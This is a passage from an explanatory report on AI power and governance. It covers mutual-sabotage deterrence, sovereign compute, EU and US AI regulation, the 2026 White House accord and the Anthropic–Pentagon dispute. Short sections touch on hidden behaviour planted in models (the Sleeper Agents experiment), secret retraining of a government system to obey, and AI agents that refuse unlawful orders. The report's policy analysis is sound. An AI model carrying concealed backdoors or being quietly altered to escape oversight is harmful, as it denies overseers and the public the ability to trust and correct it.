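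The three call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state bids for dominance because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could start with an insider tampering with a model or hackers corrupting a training run. If that failed, rivals could openly attack the data centre's power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre itself. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and work towards inspections.

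MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in what a state risks by trying. Let d be the chance that rivals detect a project in time, and s the chance that their sabotage then stops it. The project succeeds with probability

1 − ds

If d is 80% and s is 70%, the chance of success is 44%. A government that expects success to let it dominate the world might accept those odds, because failure may lose it little more than a data centre, whereas a government that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). MAIM can deter reliably only if sabotage is almost certain to work or rivals threaten something worse.

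Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that rivals would notice a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend MAIM against such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by arguing that huge data centres are hard to hide and that AI companies are vulnerable to spies. Their argument is convincing about a project's size, which satellites can roughly measure, but less so about its progress, because the decisive step could be a new training method that only a few researchers know about.

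Poor information also makes escalation more likely. By the formula for false alarms and misses, a government that considers missing a real bid for dominance 19 times as harmful as attacking an innocent project should attack once it thinks the probability of such a bid is above 5%. A government that fears superintelligence more would act on weaker evidence. Defenders of MAIM reply that sabotage can start with mild, covert steps, and that letting a rival monopolize superintelligence would be dangerous too. Both points are reasonable, but covert sabotage can look like an ordinary software failure, which makes it a poor deterrent. The victim might also blame a rival for an accidental failure.

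The third problem is where to draw the red line. The most natural choice is the point where AI improves itself with little human help, but David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need a clearer and earlier line. Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum that companies are already on, having used AI for years to write code and improve how chips run. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp line, and that states can clarify it by talking to each other. Vague lines have worked in other conflicts, but a company could automate slightly more of its research every month, and no single month's change would seem to justify a missile strike.

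MAIM could also speed up the race. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites and finish before anyone can react. Each of these makes detection harder, so rivals have to act earlier and on less evidence. Inspections would help more than extra weapons, since they raise the chance of detecting a real bid for dominance and lower the chance of attacking an innocent project. But they would require the kind of agreement that MAIM was meant to do without.

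### Building national and shared capacity

Most states can't block chip exports or threaten an American data centre. They usually respond to their dependence by building their own AI capacity, often called "sovereign AI". The aim can be to match the leading countries or only to become harder to coerce, and the two require very different amounts of money.

Almost no country can match the leaders in AI compute. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if each chip were equivalent to 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory would have about 5% of the compute that Google held at the end of 2025.

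Becoming harder to coerce is much cheaper. Suppose a country's companies and public services rent 100,000 chips from American cloud providers, but its hospitals, tax office and army need only 8,000 of them. If the government owned 10,000 chips and had an open-weight model to run on them, losing the American service would be expensive, but those essential services could keep running. The United States could then extract much less by threatening to cut the country off. The best indicator is therefore how long essential services could run without foreign suppliers, and a possible trigger for a response is a drop below one year.

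American policy now encourages other countries to buy such capacity from the United States. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* describes an American effort to sell allies complete packages of AI technology, backed by new international financing. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends addressing buyers' concerns about sovereignty by putting data centres on their soil and using confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. These measures would make spying harder, but the buyer would still need American chips, updates and perhaps engineers. A country that wants to be able to refuse American demands should find out which of its systems would stop working if the supplier left.

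Countries also have sources of leverage other than chips. Leicht argues that if the great powers restrict access to their best AI systems, middle powers will have to make themselves indispensable to one of them and show that they can protect its technology. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, have expertise in making advanced chips that the United States can't easily replace. For many countries, strengthening one such area of expertise is probably a better investment than building a small national version of ChatGPT.

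Sharing capacity lowers each country's cost but makes the partners dependent on the host. If ten countries each pay a tenth of the cost of a data centre, the one that hosts it can still switch it off. The partners would have to agree in advance who gets to use the chips in a crisis, and ideally they would build several sites.

Cooperation on rules is further along. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) finds that 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the UN, ASEAN and the African Union are converging on similar priorities, including accountability and data protection. Turbov argues that hosting these discussions is a source of power, which people overlook when they see only a race between two countries. That may be true, but official documents can agree on priorities without changing what anyone does. A better test of this power would be whether an American or Chinese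 company had changed a product because of the documents.

National programmes can make the race worse if they aim at the frontier. The Carnegie article warns that with three, four or more competitors, all of them would have less room for testing and safeguards. In the arms-race model, if n states each respond to the combined building of all the others, each builds

g / (1 − (n − 1)k)

With g = 10 and k = 0.3, two states build about 14 units each, three build 25 each and four build 100 each. A country that keeps 10,000 chips in reserve for its hospitals adds almost nothing to this buildup, because it does not need to build more when a rival does.

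### The case for restraint

Some American strategists question whether the United States needs to respond to a rival's progress in AI. *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for restraint, a school of foreign policy that favours diplomacy and trade over military commitments abroad. In this view, an AI gap between the United States and China matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. Geography and nuclear weapons already protect the United States, so China could become an AI superpower without threatening American survival.

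Lonergan and Jensen still want the United States to try to lead in AI. They recommend investing at home in data, chips and energy, loosening domestic regulation, and building economic partnerships with countries that supply what America lacks. They favour trade measures less punitive than export controls, partly because China has shown that it can retaliate. In the arms-race model, their strategy amounts to lowering k, since the United States would build what it needs and respond less to what China builds.

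The argument depends heavily on nuclear deterrence continuing to work. A country that had waited might have no time to catch up if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or if a breakthrough shifted the odds of winning a war as suddenly as in the commitment problem described earlier. *AI and Grand Strategy* does not say how to recognise a gap that has become too large. A reasonable trigger would be evidence that American nuclear forces could no longer survive a first strike. Officials would have to look for that evidence in exercises and intelligence, because chip counts and benchmark scores would not show it.

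Restraint also has consequences within the United States. Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to let the armed forces save money by replacing many people with machines. That would also leave fewer soldiers who could refuse an illegal order. Looser regulation and large public investment would strengthen technology companies, and Lonergan and Jensen describe these companies' growing influence on strategy as both a risk and an opportunity. A policy that calms relations with China could therefore still concentrate power at home in the hands of those companies and whoever commands the machines.

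## Regulation-oriented responses: competition law, AI safety law and limits on the state

A country can stay well ahead of its rivals while a few companies, or its own government, gain power over everyone else in it. General legal rules can limit that power by making it easier for customers to leave a supplier, forbidding certain threats and offers, or requiring disclosures that let courts and voters respond. Many AI laws do little of this because legislators wrote them to reduce the risk of AI systems causing damage.

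A company can have a lot of power over others while posing little safety risk, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one company sells the only software that hospitals can use to schedule operations, and the software works perfectly. A safety inspector would find nothing wrong, but the company could double its price and the hospitals would have to pay. Suppose also that a start-up with ten customers builds a model that can help people make a biological weapon. The start-up is far more dangerous than the scheduling company but has power over almost nobody. A law that measures power should cover the scheduling company, and a law that measures risk should cover the start-up.

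### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 comes closest to measuring power. It covers "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission presumes that a company meets the three conditions for being a gatekeeper once it reaches numerical thresholds, which Kirkwood (2026) sets out in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*.

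| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three years |

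A company that reaches these figures has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The Commission can also investigate a company that falls short of them and designate it on other grounds, such as customers finding it hard to switch. Article 3 of the law, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*, also covers a company that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future.

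Gatekeepers have six months to comply. Among other duties, they must let users take their data to a competitor and may not combine personal data from different services without consent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law had made digital markets fairer. More than 40 companies had products that used the new ways of moving data, and rival messaging services could now exchange messages with WhatsApp. But the Commission was judging its own work, and new services are weaker evidence that dominant companies have lost power than customers leaving them would be.

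Enforcement has been slow. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches, and four were still open. Two had ended in fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, both far below the maximum. The other had ended after Apple changed its practices.

Companies can also leave the regime. In 2025 the European Commission released a service for the first time, Meta's Facebook Marketplace, because it no longer met the numerical thresholds, according to the Commission's annual report on the law. Any trigger would benefit from a way out like this, since a shift in power can reverse.

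### Extending the Act to cloud computing and AI

On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated its first cloud gatekeepers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither service had reached the figures in the table. Cloud companies mostly sell to other organisations, so their individual users are hard to count. A hospital group with a million patients may count as one customer, even if every operation depends on its cloud provider.

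The Commission relied on evidence of dependence instead. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that the Commission considered size, user numbers and switching costs, and found that proprietary technical features make changing provider difficult. This evidence is much closer to Dahl's idea of power than a count of users is, but it also gives companies more to dispute. According to Faisal's *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (2026), Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Kirkwood puts the global market shares at 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud.

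The duties may fit cloud services less well than the designation does. Suppose the university lab from the first example would have to spend $50,000 to copy its data to another provider and $450,000 to rewrite software that uses its current provider's proprietary features. A right to move data freely would remove at most a tenth of the cost of leaving. If no other provider has spare chips, the right would not help the lab leave at all. Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of the law's articles with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law's obligations work for this market.

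The EU's Digital Markets Act does not list generative AI as a covered service, but generative AI products could still fall under it in several ways. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Digital Markets Act*, lists search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants among the covered services. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that in June 2026 large technology companies were giving the Commission details of how many people use their AI assistants. The EU has also classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a separate law on online content, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* argues that this makes gatekeeper status plausible if OpenAI meets the thresholds.

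For now, the Commission mostly uses the DMA to stop existing gatekeepers from extending their power into AI. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features and share its search data. That could help the makers of AI assistants considerably. But the DMA does not cover chips, so it does not apply to Nvidia, which dominates the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain.

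### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates risk. Anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

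The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation, a developer needs

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 29 days on 10,000 chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that comes to roughly $14 million. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the threshold. The number therefore separates large training runs from small ones, but it cannot identify the handful of companies at the frontier, and even less the ones that customers depend on.

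The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its performance in tests and its number of users. One criterion is close to a measure of power. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 business users in the EU have registered to use it. The DMA uses the same number, but with different consequences. A provider with 10,000 dependent businesses has to test its model for dangerous capabilities, but the AI Act gives those businesses no help in leaving. A simple improvement would be for the officials who collect this figure to pass it to those who enforce the DMA.

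The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August 2026. Under the DMA, the first fines came 13 months after the first investigations began. At that pace, an AI Act investigation opened on the first possible day would end in September 2027, so a lack of fines in the first few months would be little evidence of how strict enforcement will be. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

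### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed similar safety laws with narrower coverage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

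New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers there will have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits are important because the public in the other two states mostly has to rely on what developers write about themselves and what employees are willing to reveal.

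The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the paperwork, not to measure power. The laws try to prevent physical and financial damage. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If half the state's employers came to depend on one developer's model, the developer would not have to report it.

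One part of California's law does address power. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could serve researchers, like the public facility in the university example. But the cluster needs funding from the legislature, and until it is built, it gives no one an alternative source of computing.

The penalties differ enormously. The table applies each law's maximum to an imaginary developer with $50 billion in worldwide revenue.

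| Law | Maximum fine | For the imaginary developer |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide turnover (more for repeat offences) | $5 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million to $3 million |

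A $1 million fine is 0.002% of this developer's revenue, so the state laws probably depend less on fines than on bad publicity and the evidence they create for other lawsuits. The laws are also politically vulnerable. Congress declined to block state AI laws, but the Trump administration has a policy of challenging them in court, as CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) notes.

### Regulating companies instead of models

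In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies that do a great deal of frontier AI development, and that a company's spending on AI research would be a better threshold than the compute used for any one model.

One reason is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model might stay below 10²⁵ operations and still be very capable. Another reason is that many dangers come from how a company operates. For example, it may have poor security or use an unreleased model to automate its research. Rules that start when a model goes on sale come too late to address these dangers. A spending threshold also exempts a small company that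 trains one big model cheaply.

A threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would miss a company that spends little but could copy a dangerous capability from a leader. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries and partners, so the law would need to count affiliates together, as California's does. It seems sensible to keep some duties that apply to any model with the most dangerous capabilities.

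The company is a better unit than the model for measuring power, because companies lobby legislatures and can reserve scarce chips for themselves. A regulator supervising the whole company could ask how much of its compute it uses internally, which customers could not replace it within a month, and who has access to its best unreleased model. But Ball and Ramakrishnan make their case mainly in terms of risk, so a company-based law would provide this information only if legislators required it. The law would also have to cover chip makers and cloud providers, which can have great power over AI developers while spending relatively little on their own models.

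### The White House commitments

The four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026, is also company-based. It applies to a company's controls as a whole and has no compute threshold. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and create a board committee to review the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking into systems.

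On paper, an outside audit is more than California requires, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical, and no public authority can impose penalties. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee the accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the president picks its members and no statute defines their powers, the board could give the president more influence over the companies without giving the public any.

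The accord has two advantages over a law. It took effect at once while Congress was at an impasse, and it covers Nvidia, which none of the laws above treats as a source of power. Its steps could still be made law later, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Its effectiveness will depend on whether auditors report failures that companies would rather keep private, and on what happens after they do.

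### Limits on governments' own use of AI

Rules for companies, however good, do not limit the state, which controls the police and the army. The AI Act restricts the state in some ways. It bans government scoring systems that lead to unjustified treatment of citizens, and it allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. This lets someone with a secure job refuse the request, which matters more for power than the software's error rate. But the Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and a government that wants to watch its opponents is likely to call them a security threat.

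Surveillance laws often restrict what officials may collect, because until recently nobody could examine everything collected. Suppose a city lawfully keeps 100,000 hours of camera footage. Fifty officers each watching seven hours a day would need about 285 days to view it. If AI can search it overnight for everyone who visited a union office, the police have gained power without collecting more footage. Legislators can respond by regulating searches as well as collection. In 2024, a proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages in a foreign-intelligence database failed in the US House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212.

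Governments can also limit themselves through the conditions they set when they buy AI. Federal guidance from April 2025 tells American agencies to avoid becoming dependent on a single vendor. An agency could also require permanent logs, access for outside inspectors and a second supplier that can take over. Agencies can adopt these conditions quickly because they need no new statute, but the next administration can drop them just as quickly.

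Procurement conditions can also increase a government's power. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be free of "ideological dogmas". A developer that adjusts its main model to win federal contracts may change what millions of ordinary users read. A supplier that insists on its own limits on how its models are used may be penalized, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in 2026.

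### Expiry dates and systems that refuse

Expiry dates on emergency powers have a mixed record. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the September 2001 attacks, it put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions, but it later made 14 of them permanent. One of the others, which had supported the bulk collection of phone records, lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. An expiry date may do little if the person who holds the powers can also renew them. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force since 1979.

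The sunset clauses for AI systems described earlier should therefore leave renewal to the legislature, preferably after a public report on how officials used the system. They should also require officials to delete the system's records and trained model, and an inspector to confirm the deletion. A government that keeps both after its authority to track people's movements expires can resume tracking within hours.

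Another possible limit is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when the person in charge tells them not to, and that this is especially important for agents that exercise government power.

If an agency's AI systems could refuse unlawful orders, most of their refusals would probably be mistakes. Suppose the systems receive a million orders a year, ten of which are clearly unlawful. If they refuse all ten but also wrongly refuse 0.1% of the rest, they will make about 1,000 mistaken refusals, and 99% of all refusals will be wrong. Officials would soon demand a way to override the refusals. A better design would send each refusal to a reviewer outside the chain of command, who would see about four cases per working day. Emergencies would need a faster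 route, and anyone plotting to abuse power would try to use it.

The reviewer would be no help if the government had secretly retrained the system to obey. An inspector who answers to parliament could keep a fingerprint of the approved version (a short code computed from the model's files) and regularly compare it with that of the version in use. This would detect changes to the model but not a second system hidden from the inspector, so oversight also requires people who would notice such a system and could safely report it.

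### State control and dispersed private power

Laws that weaken companies interact with laws that strengthen the state. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, says governments can control AI directly, mostly through regulation, and can influence how concentrated private power is, for instance through competition law. These two levers can be combined in four ways.

| | Dispersed private power | Concentrated private power |
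|---|---|---|
| Strong state control | Companies serve the state's aims (China) | The state and a few large companies counterbalance each other (the EU under the AI Act) |
| Weak state control | Many companies compete and nobody steers | A few companies act largely unchecked |

CERRE recommends that the EU move towards moderate state control and a more competitive industry. The AI Act on its own leaves the EU with stronger state control and a less competitive industry, while the DMA and competition law push it towards more competition. In CERRE's assessment, US federal policy has moved closer to China's model since mid-2025, because the government has tried to steer everything from energy supply to technical standards to win an AI race.

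Competition law affects how well a government can enforce AI safety law. When a few companies dominate, a regulator has fewer to watch, but each is strong enough to bargain with the government or capture it. With hundreds of companies, none can easily resist an order, but officials may not know what they are all doing. A government that wants effective safety rules therefore has a reason to care about market structure, and breaking up dominant companies can make inspections harder.

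The map is less helpful for judging the state's own power. China has some very large AI companies, but CERRE counts private power there as dispersed because the companies are subordinate to the government, which doesn't make it any easier for a citizen to refuse an order. The vertical lever also groups together countries with equally strict rules, even if courts can stop the government from misusing its control in only some of them. It would make sense to add a third dimension for how well courts, legislatures and voters check the state.

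Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave support or input to CERRE's project. CERRE says it guarantees academic independence. Its call for DMA enforcement goes against both companies' interests, at least now that they are cloud gatekeepers, but its preference for only moderate state control would suit them better.

### Do the rules restrain anyone?

Critics of regulation often argue that it protects large companies from small ones. A rule that costs $5 million to comply with takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. There is good evidence that regulation can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after the EU's data protection law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, the market among those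 vendors became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its smaller competitors.

Thresholds that exempt smaller companies are the obvious way to keep regulation from entrenching large ones. The DMA imposes no compliance costs on companies that aren't gatekeepers, so it is unlikely to entrench the gatekeepers, and the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws protects most start-ups. The entrenchment criticism applies more to the AI Act, because its compute threshold has no revenue condition. As chips get cheaper, more small developers will cross that threshold unless the Commission uses its power to raise it.

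Laws also respond slowly. The Commission says that AWS and Azure have held a durable position for nearly two decades, and it took more than a year to designate them after it began investigating. They have until June 2027 to comply. In the same period, an AI developer can release several generations of models. This delay is tolerable where power changes slowly, as it has in cloud computing, but much worse if a lead in AI could become permanent within a year. The Commission could shorten the delay by using its power to designate companies that it foresees becoming entrenched, but it would find a forecast harder to defend in court than evidence of existing market share.

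Capture is a danger wherever a regulator needs the cooperation of the companies it regulates. The Commission describes constant dialogue with gatekeepers as its main method of enforcement. Dialogue may produce better technical solutions than litigation. But the gatekeepers know their systems far better than officials do, and outsiders have complained that they see too little of the discussions. Publishing what each company proposed and what the Commission changed would make capture easier to detect.

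Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that more regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI. A bank that uses AI to approve loans may respond to new rules by involving its legal, compliance, ethics and security departments. This splits authority between them, some of the new committees have no power to stop anything, and the bank still depends on a vendor whose model it cannot inspect. Eventually nobody feels entitled to switch the system off. Frimpong does not test this theory on data or claim that this happens everywhere, but the mechanism is believable.

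The bank can avoid part of the problem by giving each department that oversees the system the power to stop it alone. Suppose there are six departments, and each independently has a 90% chance of acting promptly when something goes wrong. If all six must agree to stop the system, the chance of a prompt stop is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If any one of them can stop it, the chance is above 99.99%. Requiring many people to agree before a dangerous system starts protects the public, but the same requirement endangers the public when it applies to stopping the system. A regulator could check how quickly the bank can stop the system by ordering an unannounced drill and timing how long it takes to suspend the system and process loans without it, which would show much more about control than counting committees.

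### Competition law against a safety agreement

Competition law and AI safety law can also conflict. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

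A hypothetical example shows why labs might want an agreement. Suppose two labs can race or pause for six months of safety testing. If both race, each expects to gain $4 billion. If both pause, they avoid costly accidents and each gains $6 billion. If only one pauses, it gains $2 billion and its competitor gains $8 billion. Each lab gains $2 billion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused.

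Two companies that agree to keep prices high could face the same payoffs as two that agree to pause AI development. The two agreements differ in their effect on everyone else, which the companies' own gains do not measure. A pause might prevent a disaster, or it might let the leading companies save money on research while customers wait for better products. The plaintiffs don't object if each company slows down on its own. Their lawyer argues that private deals between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI safety, a concern about power as much as about price.

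To win under US law, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Public statements of support on the same day are stronger evidence, but they are not a promise to delay a particular model. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress should decide whether competition is harmful in a particular industry.

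Competitors may, however, generally lobby the government together, even for rules that restrict competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for AI regulation. A law requiring every frontier developer to test for six months would achieve the same pause as the agreement, and voters could remove the lawmakers who wrote it.

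Congress has not passed such a law. Amodei's essay suggested that the government could enable talks between the labs without taking part. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could safely allow labs to share accident reports and testing methods, since sharing these doesn't limit what they sell. But if labs agree to pause model releases and decide themselves when the pause starts and ends, they gain joint control over how fast the whole market moves. A public authority should therefore set both dates and be able to end the pause early.

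Eleven days after the lawsuit, Nvidia's Jensen Huang described AI developers as "moving together as one" at the White House, alongside the other chief executives, according to Duball. The accord commits them to audits and controls, which are unlikely to concern a competition authority. If they later use the same forum to agree on a pace of development, that agreement could still be illegal, even with the president present.

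## Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, which was also the deadline for the American military and its contractors to remove the company's software from their networks. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused a demand from the Pentagon, which then excluded it as a supplier. In June, it had switched off its two newest models because of a Commerce Department order. These disputes are useful for studying power because both sides used threats or orders, and outsiders could see at least some of what happened next.

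### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with the company is Judge Rita Lin's ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also entered a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

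In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

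Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The second argument would apply to a city whose police could suddenly use AI to search 100,000 hours of lawfully kept camera footage.

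Hegseth's main objection was that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

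Both sides had a reasonable concern about power. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. But "all lawful uses" lets whoever interprets the law set the limits, and in secret military programmes that is mostly the government.

"Veto" was an exaggeration, though, because Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a use that broke the terms.

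### Two laws and two opposite rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
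| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon wrote down its reasons one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion. Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract on 4 March, two days after his memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and said "we are very close here". Lin also thought that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They do conflict as assessments of risk, but they work well together as threats because both make refusal worse for Anthropic.

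During the case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could alter a model already in use and argued instead that it might hide changes in a future version. The appeals court accepted this argument. The court read "manipulate" to cover a supplier that openly controls how its product works, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

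The worry about future versions is legitimate. The Sleeper Agents experiment described earlier suggests that a buyer could fail to remove behaviour a developer had hidden in a model. But any developer could hide such behaviour, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. Buying from several developers and testing each new version would have addressed the risk without singling out one company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The government's lawyer replied that the government had needed to act quickly.

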